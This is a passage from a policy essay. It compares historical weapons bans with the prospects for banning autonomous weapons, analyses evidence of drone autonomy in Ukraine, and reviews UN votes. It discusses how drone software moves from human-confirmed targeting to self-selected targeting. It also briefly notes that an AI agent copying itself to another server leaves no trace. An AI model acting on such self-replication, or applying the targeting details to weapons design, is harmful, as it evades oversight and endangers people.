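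In a 2019 post for the ICRC's law blog, the scholar Neil Renic concluded from this that the best chance for a ban comes when a battle-ready weapon is imminent, because the danger then looks real and no army yet depends on the weapon. Campaigners who start much earlier meet indifference, as Sweden and Switzerland did. Renic's account improves on the claim that earlier is better, but he illustrates it with only one successful ban. Military aircraft were also imminent in 1907, and that made the leading air powers less willing to accept a ban.

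Blinding lasers were easy to do without. The protocol banning them covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, aim, dazzle people temporarily and kill. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that the ban succeeded because states knew exactly what they were giving up and had other ways to achieve the same effect. She was answering Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which had offered the laser ban as a model for banning "killer robots".

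Crootof combined her own historical study with Watts's and listed twelve traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. It helps, for example, if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, if it resembles weapons already regulated, or if it causes needless suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. It also helps if the ban is narrow and other states can spot violations. In her view, only one of the twelve, active campaigning by civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The others were irrelevant or inconclusive, or counted against it.

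Only one item on the list, whether armed forces have already integrated the weapon, directly concerns timing. Crootof thought autonomous weapons failed this test too, since some were in use by 2015. But if she was right about the rest, a ban would have faced most of the same obstacles ten or twenty years earlier. Human Rights Watch had acknowledged that autonomous weapons could transform warfare in a way blinding lasers could not, but argued that this made a ban more urgent. That may well be true, but a more urgent need for a ban does not make states more willing to give the weapons up.

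Her verdict applies to autonomous weapons as a single category. A ban on those that select people as targets would do better on her list, because it would be narrower and armies could use piloted drones instead, at least where the radio link works. Violations would still be hard to detect. The lawyer Natalie Nunn proposes such a ban in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), along with strict rules for other autonomous functions. Nunn points out that the laser protocol has the same structure, since it forbids one use of lasers without banning the others.

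### Mines and cluster munitions

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near. In 1980 a CCW protocol required armies to keep mines away from civilians and, in some circumstances, mark minefields with signs or fences. Many armies ignored the rules. By the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries, and mines had killed thousands of civilians.

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. When members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met to review its landmine rules in 1995, only 14 states supported a ban, and in 1996 the members adopted a revised protocol that still allowed the mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW. In 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, long after armies everywhere had adopted the weapon. The treaty's members have since removed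 or destroyed more than 53 million mines.

Cluster munitions were also banned after they had been used in war. These bombs and shells scatter small explosives over a wide area, and the ones that fail to go off can kill civilians years later. In the Kosovo war of 1999, American and British aircraft dropped about 380,000 of these explosives. Even at the specified failure rate of 5 per cent, nearly 20,000 would have remained on the ground. In 2008, 94 states signed a treaty banning cluster munitions.

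Both treaties are reactive bans, and both show how earlier use can weaken a ban, since the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Scharre and Lamberth also describe how states protected weapons they already owned by adjusting the definitions. For example, Australia made sure that the cluster-munitions treaty would not cover an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank explosives. Such exemptions narrowed the ban but made agreement possible. The treaty forbids members to use cluster munitions "under any circumstances" and leaves the exceptions to the definition, so it keeps the moral force of a total ban.

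The treaties' effect on states that stayed out is harder to judge. In 2014 the United States promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, but President Trump dropped the promise in 2020. Russia has used both anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine. Scharre's standard is that a ban without the main military powers is meaningless, and by that standard these treaties failed. But they have probably helped people, such as farmers, in countries that cleared their minefields.

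### The withdrawals since 2025

Lithuania left the cluster-munitions treaty on 6 March 2025. According to SIPRI, no state had withdrawn from a humanitarian arms-control treaty before. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then announced that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland had left by 20 February 2026.

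All five governments cited security concerns related to Russia's war in Ukraine. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. They wanted their forces free to choose any weapons that might help defend the border, and they promised to follow the laws of war. Ukraine can't complete a withdrawal from the mine treaty while it is at war, so in July 2025 it announced it was suspending its participation.

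Nunn sees the withdrawals as evidence that bans are fragile when they come after armies have built a weapon into their plans. But these governments had given up their mines years earlier. They left because a neighbour had become more dangerous, which raised the value of a weapon that slows invading infantry. Finland had considered leaving as early as 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the Cold War many governments may have felt they were giving up weapons they no longer needed.

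Much older restrictions on firearms also depended on the level of threat. Henry VIII of England limited gun ownership to the rich in 1523, then reversed himself in 1543 when he went to war with France. Even very wide use can be reversed if a country feels safe enough, as happened in Japan. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns when Japan invaded Korea in 1592, but after 1603 the new rulers brought gunmaking under state control and let it dwindle. They faced almost no serious enemy, and guns hardly mattered in Japan for some 250 years, until American warships arrived in 1853.

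A pre-emptive ban could also lose members if the weapon it prohibits became more valuable. The ban on blinding lasers has not faced this pressure, because no government believes that these lasers would stop an invasion. Most members of the Mine Ban Treaty, about 160 countries, have stayed in it, although few of them border Russia.

### Submarines, and rules that a weapon can't follow

At the 1899 Hague conference, Russia proposed a ban on submarines, but the delegates voted it down. Many of them thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts. States later applied the rules for surface warships to submarines, and confirmed this in treaties in 1930 and 1936. These rules required a submarine to warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it.

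A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only advantage, and it had no room for another ship's crew. Germany largely followed the rules at the start of both world wars. Each time, Britain armed its merchant ships, which made surfacing even more dangerous, and Germany stopped complying. The United States had condemned German submarine attacks in 1915, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

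A rule requiring human approval for every drone strike could run into the same difficulty, because a drone that needs approval can't attack once the enemy jams its link. The rule would be easier to keep for attacks on fixed targets, which a person can approve before launch.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest another approach, which is to ban something that outsiders can see, even if it isn't the real concern. Cold War treaties banned or limited whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because inspectors could not easily tell which missiles carried nuclear ones. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones that hunt people could likewise ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. This rule would be the easiest to verify, but wide use has made it one of the hardest to accept, because it would now take away the piloted drones that Russia and Ukraine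 fly every day.

### A ban on products already on sale

The best-known ban on a product in wide civilian use is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It covers gases that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that firms put in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The first version of the treaty only required industrial countries to cut their consumption by half. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely and later brought the date forward, to 1996 for industrial countries and 2010 for developing ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty.

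Whole industries were locked in to CFCs, so the negotiators phased the gases out gradually. They gave developing countries more time and money, allowed exceptions such as asthma inhalers, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out of the treaty. Chemical companies could make money from the substitutes. Cheating could also be detected from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China without inspecting a factory.

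The Montreal Protocol shows that wide commercial use alone does not rule out a ban. It is a poor guide to weapons, because giving up CFCs did not make a country easier to attack. AI agents fall somewhere between the two. Banning one behaviour, such as self-replication, would leave companies with agents that do most of the same work, much as substitutes for CFCs kept refrigerators running. But CFCs can be measured in the atmosphere, and an agent that copies itself to another server leaves no comparable trace. Governments that regard AI as a source of military strength will also worry about rivals in a way that they never did over CFCs.

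### Timing or military value?

Watts proposes six criteria for predicting whether states will accept limits on a weapon: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat the wounds, how far it disrupts the existing order, and its notoriety. Deployment is the criterion that corresponds to the claim about timing, and Watts finds that widely deployed weapons tend to be hard to regulate. However, Scharre and Lamberth read both Watts and Crootof as treating effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

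Scharre and Lamberth reach a similar conclusion. They weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible people think it is, then ask whether a ban would be practical. That depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it, whether others can check that they do, and how many states have to agree. Timing affects all of these factors but doesn't decide them. Scharre and Lamberth see much the same trade-off in early action as Collingridge did. They advise negotiators who act early to define a weapon by its purpose, as the laser protocol does, because technical details such as "projectiles" soon go out of date.

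Three comparisons among these cases partly separate the effect of timing from that of military value. The three bans of 1899 came from the same conference, yet one lapsed, one broke down and one lasted. Early action can't explain the difference, and the ban that lasted covered a weapon already in use. Gas was banned both before and after its use in war, and the later ban worked better. The mine treaty stayed the same while the threat from Russia grew, and the members that felt most exposed left. In each comparison, military value explains the result better than timing does, provided that value includes the availability of substitutes and the risk of retaliation.

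Timing still matters, because use can change how much militaries value a weapon. Militaries learned from fighting that gas was less useful than they had hoped and that submarines were far more useful. Watts (2016) applied his criteria to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous weapons* and thought a treaty unlikely in the near future, largely because the weapons' effectiveness was still uncertain. Trabucco's generalisation is that efforts to ban a technology "usually collapse" once it is central to military power, and this would apply to autonomous weapons if use proves them decisive.

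Campaign strategy is another possible explanation for the lack of a treaty. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and mines. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary by IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute where Rosert works, they argue that states can't ban autonomous weapons as a category, as they did mines. Rosert and Sauer propose requiring meaningful human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target instead. If they are right, campaigners lost time by copying a model that did not fit, and the spread of drones is not the main reason there is no treaty yet.

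World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed through two review cycles over ten years, partly because of the pandemic. Leaving sooner might have produced a treaty before drones spread, but the largest military powers would probably have stayed out of it, as they did with the mine and cluster-munitions treaties.

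The evidence for the verdict in favour of military value is weak. There are fewer than a dozen useful cases, and Crootof's list has more traits than there are good cases to test them on. Some cases also influenced others. The mine treaty probably made the cluster-munitions treaty easier to reach, and the gas bans drew on a much older taboo against poison. The weapons differ in so many ways that a different choice of cases could change the result. Military value is also hard to measure independently of the outcome, because people may call a weapon marginal just because states gave it up.

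The table omits some of the most relevant evidence. Armies everywhere adopted the machine gun, but no major conference tried to ban it, so it is not counted among the failures. If diplomats tend not to propose bans on weapons that armies already rely on, the table includes only the more promising attempts at reactive bans, which makes late action look more successful than it is. Pre-emptive bans are also hard to judge. Nobody can tell how many armies would have bought blinding lasers without the protocol, so its 31 years of success may owe as much to a lack of demand as to the ban.

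## Battlefield observation: how much autonomy the drones in Ukraine have

Armies could learn from the war in Ukraine how useful autonomous weapons are, as they learned about gas and submarines in earlier wars, but only if someone is using autonomous weapons there. News reports often call any drone with some clever software an "AI drone", which hides large differences in autonomy. Both armies fly enormous numbers of drones. Last-mile guidance, which steers a drone into a target that a soldier has chosen, was first used on a small scale and is now routine. Drones that choose their own targets appeared mainly in tests until the summer of 2026, and Russia may have begun to use them more regularly since.

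Nearly everyone who supplies figures has a stake in what they show. Ukrainian officials want air defences from their allies, manufacturers want orders, and some of the best-informed analysts in Washington want the Pentagon to move faster.

### Drones of every kind

In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024.

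By mid-2026 it was using hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types, and drones flew roughly 80 per cent of both sides' strike missions. These later figures come from CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), in which Bondar and Matt Mande urge the American military to build better software for commanding drones. That gives them a reason to stress how much drones matter, but even a much lower share would mean that both armies depend on drones.

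Most of these drones need a lot of people to operate them. Bondar and Mande count three to six for one small drone hitting one target, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the attack. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. People steered the machines from a distance, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the operation. We can therefore learn very little about autonomous weapons from the huge number of drones in Ukraine.

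### Last-mile guidance

CSIS's 2025 study found that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024. That is about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. At the 2026 rate of use, Ukraine would go through 10,000 drones in a day or two. The percentage is rough because it compares an order with a year's production, and because units could also add guidance to drones they already had.

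According to Bondar, autonomous navigation, which includes last-mile guidance, raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If each drone independently hits with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones per hit on average, and the chance that at least one of n drones hits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of drones that hit | Average drones per hit | Drones needed for a 90% chance of a hit |
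|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 22 |
| 20% | 5 | 11 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2 |

The averages match Bondar's other figures of eight or nine drones per target without guidance and one or two with it. They fit less well with the same study's statement that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. An increase from 20 to 70 per cent is 3.5-fold, but one from 10 to 80 per cent is eightfold. The last column also assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently of the others, but a jammer that stops one drone will probably stop the next.

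The hit rates also warrant caution because they come from interviews, partly with companies that sell the software, and nobody ran a controlled trial. Ukrainian forces count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough. Units may also have used their best drones on the easiest targets, or on the hardest.

If the middle of each range is right, guided drones, at 0.5 per cent of the total, would have made about 2.5 per cent of the hits. They would make half of all hits once one drone in six was guided. An army can therefore come to depend on guidance while most of its drones still lack it.

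Accounts from 2026 describe much wider use but give no percentage to compare with the 0.5 per cent. Bondar and Mande call target recognition and navigation assistance "already routine" in Ukraine. Meduza, a Russian news outlet critical of the Kremlin, reports in *NYT* (2026) that both sides use machine vision at scale, but only in the final stage, after an operator has chosen the target. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian drone firms, said in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that AI can make an army "10,000 times more effective". He sells such drones, so the number is best read as advertising. NPR also reported that dozens of Ukrainian units already use his company's autonomous drone. That figure is more useful, although it doesn't show how many drones each unit flies.

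Some conditions for lock-in are present. Bondar found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in between half an hour and a day, whereas flying by hand had taken extensive practice. An army that relied on such brief training would run short of skilled operators, as the US Army did with the Patriot. But in early 2025, Ukraine's drone schools still taught both manual and assisted flying.

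More importantly, last-mile guidance provides this whole gain even when a soldier chooses the target. The proposals that Austria and the ICRC favour would allow drones used this way. A government that depends on last-mile guidance would resist a badly drafted ban that covered such guidance, but this dependence gives it no reason to resist a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. There is no comparable measurement of what the extra autonomy in those weapons adds.

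### Weapons that choose their own targets

Bondar concluded in March 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, mainly because the technology was not good enough, and that people still made the decisions to attack. At least one exception had reportedly occurred by then. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten small drones towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they found, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. The company's owner, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said the trial took place in 2024, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, and his company has not repeated it. The two deaths are inferred, because the drones sent back no video and had no other link to their operators, so nobody watched them attack, and Kokhanovskyy has a product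 to promote.

In other cases, the software does more than guide a drone but less than select its target. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, describes three Ukrainian drones that flew at night towards a Russian position and coordinated the timing of their strike with each other. If soldiers had already picked the position, they chose the target and the software determined when to strike it.

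Russia's best-known candidate for an autonomous weapon is a drone called the V2U. In their 2026 CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande are inconsistent about how autonomous Russia's systems are. They write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, with the V2U. Later they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Definitions may explain part of the difference. By end-to-end autonomy they mean a machine that takes a goal and works out its own route, its target and how to strike, and a drone could fall well short of that and still count as an autonomous weapon. However, the stronger claim also helps their argument that the United States must start experimenting.

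In September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises President Zelenskyy on defence technology, reportedly said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine. According to *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* ("Russia has long used such technologies"), an article by Skubei (2026) for the Russian state outlet RT, he named the V2U and a new version of the Molniya, a small winged drone, as autonomous. He added that Russian systems could recognise a soldier by his weapon, and that Ukraine did not yet use the technology on a large scale. RT had reason to promote a Russian lead and Beskrestnov had reason to warn of one, and the article does not corroborate his statement. If he is right about recognising soldiers, Russia has the kind of weapon that the ICRC most wants to prohibit.

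Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza noted that, as of late August, no one had reported deaths from those tests.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The most closely examined case is the strike of 6 July 2026. About six small Russian drones flew together towards the city without transmitting radio signals. One headed for a petrol station, failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) gives the names and the detail about the building.

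*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), in The New York Times, gives the fullest account. Operators picked the station, and software trained on images to recognise propane tanks was to choose the aiming point there. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

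Investigators reached this view from several pieces of evidence, of unequal weight.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from the group | Nobody was steering by radio | Whether the drone flew to fixed coordinates or searched for a target |
| A camera and a small commercial computer | The drone could interpret images in flight | Whether it did so to navigate or to choose what to hit |
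| Stored pictures of the terrain | It could follow landmarks | How it chose a target |
| Code listing the kinds of object to attack | Its software could pick a target | Whether it had picked one on this flight |

The code is the only item that separates an autonomous weapon from a drone that navigates well, and it is the hardest for outsiders to check. Ukrainian officials said they could read it because the Russians had not encrypted the computer. Ukrainian experts, officers and forensic investigators examined the wreckage. They showed reporters the debris of two similar drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia, which makes the computer, confirmed the computer's model from photographs. That independent confirmation covers only the hardware. Meduza pointed out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the Times article.

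Some later versions of the story made stronger claims than the original. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian self-targeting drone killing civilians. In a short item for Semafor, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Ruberry (2026) reported that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, a claim that covers soldiers as well as civilians. Even the phrase "guided entirely by AI" in Kramer's headline fits poorly with the fact that operators picked the petrol station.

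It is also unclear that autonomy in choosing targets caused the deaths. The drone crashed into a wall before reaching the tanks, and one flying blindly to fixed coordinates might have done the same. People made the worst decision, which was to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officers told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and tanks in petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres. This makes the case harder for campaigners to use to turn the public against autonomous weapons. Defenders of the technology can also argue, as some experts told Kramer, that future weapons ought to have AI because a shell can't detect what it is about to hit.

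Russia's drone tests in Zaporizhzhia were a sustained trial against an inhabited city rather than a single experiment. Ukraine dates the tests to May 2026, the drones came in waves, and Ukrainians had found similar wreckage before 6 July. Kramer's sources still called the system experimental.

### The attacks on Kyiv in December 2026

Attacks on Kyiv are evidence that Russia has gone beyond trials. Russia launched 77 drones at Ukraine overnight into 2 December, 52 of them jet-powered, according to Ukrainian Air Force figures in Rannou (2026), *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day*. Jet-powered drones then struck the capital in daylight. One set fire to more than a dozen cars beside the National Opera and damaged the German embassy opposite. On 3 December another hit the roof of a shopping centre and killed at least four people. One more person died when a drone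 struck a block of flats.

The Financial Times, citing analysts and Ukrainian officials, reported that Russia was increasingly sending drones with AI target detection against Kyiv to get past Ukrainian jamming, according to a Ukrainian summary by Skuratov (2026), *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, likewise described the drones of 2 December as using an autonomous guidance system. She also reported the analyst Ivan Luzghin's count of 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv by day within 48 hours. Luzghin believes Russia is using the city as a test range and learning from footage residents post online.

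None of these accounts includes wreckage evidence like that from Zaporizhzhia, and "autonomous guidance" can mean only navigation without satellites. Investigators had seen other explanations for accurate strikes only weeks earlier. In October, *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) described a part from a Russian long-range drone that measured the Earth's magnetic field for navigation. The same month, *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reported that Russian long-range drones over Kyiv carried cameras and relayed radio signals to one another through a mesh network. Such a network could let a remote operator watch through a drone's camera and steer it to a target. From the ground, that strike would look much like one by a drone that chose its own target.

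Beskrestnov told the Financial Times that a jammed drone running the standard program keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, while one running a different program strikes wherever it is. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) reported Beskrestnov's view that jammed drones were now striking wherever they were, and that electronic warfare could neither bring them down nor redirect them. A drone that keeps searching for a target is an autonomous weapon by any ordinary definition, but one that hits whatever is beneath it doesn't select a target and is closer to a stray shell.

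He was also making a case for help. According to Shandra (2026), in *Russia "terrorizes Kyiv" with attack drones in broad daylight, killing nine*, he stressed that all the effective missiles against these drones are imported, and Zelenskyy appealed to Ukraine's partners for air defences after the attack. Casualty totals don't show how autonomous the drones are either. On 2 December a cruise missile killed six people at a bus station in Kharkiv, so other weapons account for most of that day's national toll.

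If the Financial Times is right, Russia has started to use self-targeting drones regularly against a large city. The reported several dozen drones in two days are still very few compared with the hundreds of thousands that Ukraine alone flies in a month. The strikes came after the November talks in Geneva had failed, so they can't explain that failure, though the earlier tests might have influenced it.

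### Jamming, and other answers to it

Scharre explained that jamming pushes armies towards autonomy. Defenders place jammers around what they most want to protect, and hills or buildings block the signal as a drone descends, so the radio link tends to fail near the target, when the pilot needs it most. Last-mile guidance can then take over, but only if the pilot has already marked a target.

The pressure to make drones autonomous is greatest for attacks far behind the front. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, explains that without satellite links or a chain of relays, a long-range drone can attack only places whose coordinates its operators already know. To hit a moving target, it needs either a connection or the ability to search an area and choose a target itself. Molfar and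 AIN think this is why Russia is deliberately working towards full autonomy. They add that even an error rate of 25 per cent would not deter an attacker with enough cheap drones. This is alarming because it suggests that armies may not wait until the software is reliable.

Armies at the front also get around jamming with fibre-optic drones. These unroll a thin cable that carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they now make up about 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, one of the country's several fighting forces, up from about a fifth. A soldier watches the target until the moment of impact, so people in this force still take part in the decision to strike, although jamming was expected to force them out of it.

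Russia is doing the same. In November 2026 Beskrestnov reported that Russian troops had stepped up their use of Molniya drones on cables in several sectors, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). But the cable limits how far the drone can go. Ukraine has also begun to put up a fence-like device that snags and cuts the cable, as Chapple describes in Radio Svoboda's *«Розумний колючий дріт»* ("Smart barbed wire").

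| Answer to jamming | Who chooses the target | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | The pilot, during the flight | Length of the cable, and obstacles that cut it |
| Mesh radio network | The pilot, during the flight | Needs other drones within radio range |
| Navigation without satellites | Planners, before launch | Works only against fixed targets |
| Last-mile guidance | The pilot, before the link fails | The pilot has to see the target first |
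| Target selection by software | The software | May attack the wrong thing |

Only the last of these would fall under a ban on autonomous weapons. An army that gave it up could still fight despite jamming in most situations, much as armies that gave up expanding bullets still had ordinary ones. The loss would matter most in long-range attacks on moving targets.

Fibre-optic cable protects drones from jamming, but it doesn't relieve the shortage of soldiers, which also pushes Ukraine toward autonomy. Bondar found that Ukraine's central aim was to take its people out of direct combat because Russia far outnumbers it. Drone pilots have become prime targets, as Kramer notes, and every flight of a cable drone needs a pilot. If one person could launch twenty drones and walk away, a force short of people would want those drones even if its radio links were perfect. The success of fibre-optic control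 is good evidence that jamming doesn't make autonomous weapons inevitable, but weaker evidence that armies will be content without them.

### When a software change crosses the line

Last-mile guidance and target selection share much of their software because both require the drone to recognise an object in a camera image and track it during the approach. Bondar reported that Ukrainian systems could recognise targets from about one kilometre away in combat and up to two kilometres in good conditions. The drone remains semi-autonomous because it waits for a soldier to confirm the target. Molfar and AIN conclude that removing this confirmation is the only step left before full autonomy, and that existing hardware and software allow it.

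So a software change can turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one, at least if the drone already has a camera and enough computing power. Any promise to disarm would therefore leave in place the fear of cheating that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Counting airframes would not help inspectors much, because the same model can be piloted or autonomous. Russia flies the Molniya on a cable with a pilot watching, and the drones in Zaporizhzhia that apparently picked their own targets were also Molniyas. Bondar found that Ukrainian firms sell autonomy as separate modules that fit many kinds of drone. There are some outward signs of autonomy. A drone with a camera and a computer but no antenna or cable can't be under anyone's control in flight, and a treaty could require every armed drone with a camera to have a working link. That rule would also catch drones that use the camera only to navigate to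 fixed coordinates, as some cruise missiles have done since the 1980s, and it would miss any drone that has a link but operates without using it.

The behaviour of jammed drones over Kyiv suggests a more precise way to define what to prohibit. Every drone needs an instruction for what to do when it loses contact or can't find its target. It can fly home, crash somewhere harmless, carry on to the target a person chose, or look for a new one. If it looks for a new one, the defender's jamming has turned it into an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. Negotiators could forbid that instruction without having to define autonomy in general, but it is only a few lines of code that a unit could quickly change.

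A weapon can become autonomous in practice even if its software doesn't change. Molfar and AIN cite SIPRI research on operators who receive more suggestions from software in less time and check each one less carefully, until confirming a target is a formality. A log would record that a person pressed the button, but showing that the person made a real choice would require the timing of each decision and perhaps a test of how often operators refuse.

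Bondar and Mande argue that the focus should be on command software rather than drones. Ukraine's Delta, which began in 2016 as a volunteers' digital map, now combines reports from sensors and tracks whose drone is where. They expect such software to assign targets without an operator soon, and they want the American definition of an autonomous weapon to cover it. Their reasoning is sound, because if a command program picks the targets and sends each drone to fixed coordinates, no single drone counts as autonomous even though no person chose the targets. But the wider definition would also cover planning software that armies already depend on, which makes agreement harder.

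Evidence from Zaporizhzhia suggests that checking drones after an attack is more promising than checking them before it. Some drones there failed to explode, and investigators could read in their computers which objects the software was meant to attack, without having to enter a Russian base. This was possible only because the Russians had left the data unencrypted. Ukrainian firms already encrypt their software so that the enemy can't copy it, and Bondar recommends doing so to keep a technical lead. If Russia does the same, investigators will still recover cameras and computers, but they will lose the only evidence that showed which objects the drones were meant to attack.

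## The diplomatic record: votes and drafts as drone use grew

Last-mile guidance became routine in Ukraine between 2024 and 2026, while governments voted every year on autonomous weapons at the UN in New York and worked on a draft agreement in Geneva. If wide use makes governments more opposed to a prohibition, those that field the weapons should shift further toward opposition than those that don't. Their diplomats could be expected to say that their forces depend on the weapons, or at least to oppose clauses that would restrict weapons already in service.

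Diplomats are willing to say that their countries need other weapons for defence. The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) is the verbatim record of delegates explaining their votes on landmines and autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023. Pakistan called reliance on landmines "an integral part of Pakistan's defence". Cuba said it could not give them up while the United States remained hostile, and Egypt and Iran spoke of countries with long borders to guard. The objections to the resolution on autonomous weapons were mostly different. Iran complained that nobody had defined the weapons, South Korea disliked the idea of a deadline, and South Africa, which supported the resolution, didn't want to pay for a report on views that states had already given in Geneva. Russia came closest to the landmine arguments by saying that autonomous weapons were useful.

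### Four years of votes

The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each resolution first, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. Attendance varies, so the table covers only the committee votes. The 2023 totals come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* and from Computer Weekly, which listed the abstentions. The later figures come from three announcements by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots: *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2026).

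| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of votes cast in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 92.7% |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 91.0% |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 92.3% |
| 2026 | 163 | – | – | – |

Comparing a committee vote with a full Assembly vote can produce a false trend. Kmentt (2025), in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, wrote that 164 states backed the first resolution and 166 the second, which looks like a small gain. But 164 is the committee's total for 2023, and 166 is the full Assembly's for 2024. Between those years, support fell by three votes in the committee and rose by 14 in the full Assembly, from the 152 reported in Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Support in the full Assembly then fell to 164 on 1 December 2025, with six against and seven abstaining, according to the UN library's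 entry for the resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

Most of these changes come from how many delegations voted. Eight fewer voted in the committee in 2025 than in 2024, so the number in favour fell even though the share rose slightly. Support stayed between 91 and 93 per cent for three years, while drones with AI guidance went from a small Ukrainian order to routine use. In 2026 the number in favour nearly returned to its 2023 level.

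The Assembly also asked for more each year. In 2023 it requested a report from the Secretary-General on states' views. In 2024 it set up talks in New York open to all UN members. In 2025 it called on the parties to the CCW to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". About the same share of states voted for each resolution.

These votes are only a rough measure of states' positions, however. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a SIPRI study based on confidential interviews with diplomats from every UN region, found that supporters of a treaty seem to have kept the New York work modest to retain the support of a small group of mostly Western states that regard the CCW as the only proper forum. Votes on a non-binding resolution designed to be easy to support could hide considerable hardening in states' positions. The extra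 abstentions in 2024 may reflect the dispute over forums, because that year's resolution created the New York talks, and the United States and Australia had both said a year earlier that they did not want a parallel process.

### How six governments voted

Individual governments' positions are more informative than the totals. The table combines the 2023 committee vote with the full Assembly's vote of December 2025, recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Both lists name only the states that opposed or abstained, so a state missing from a list either voted in favour or did not vote.

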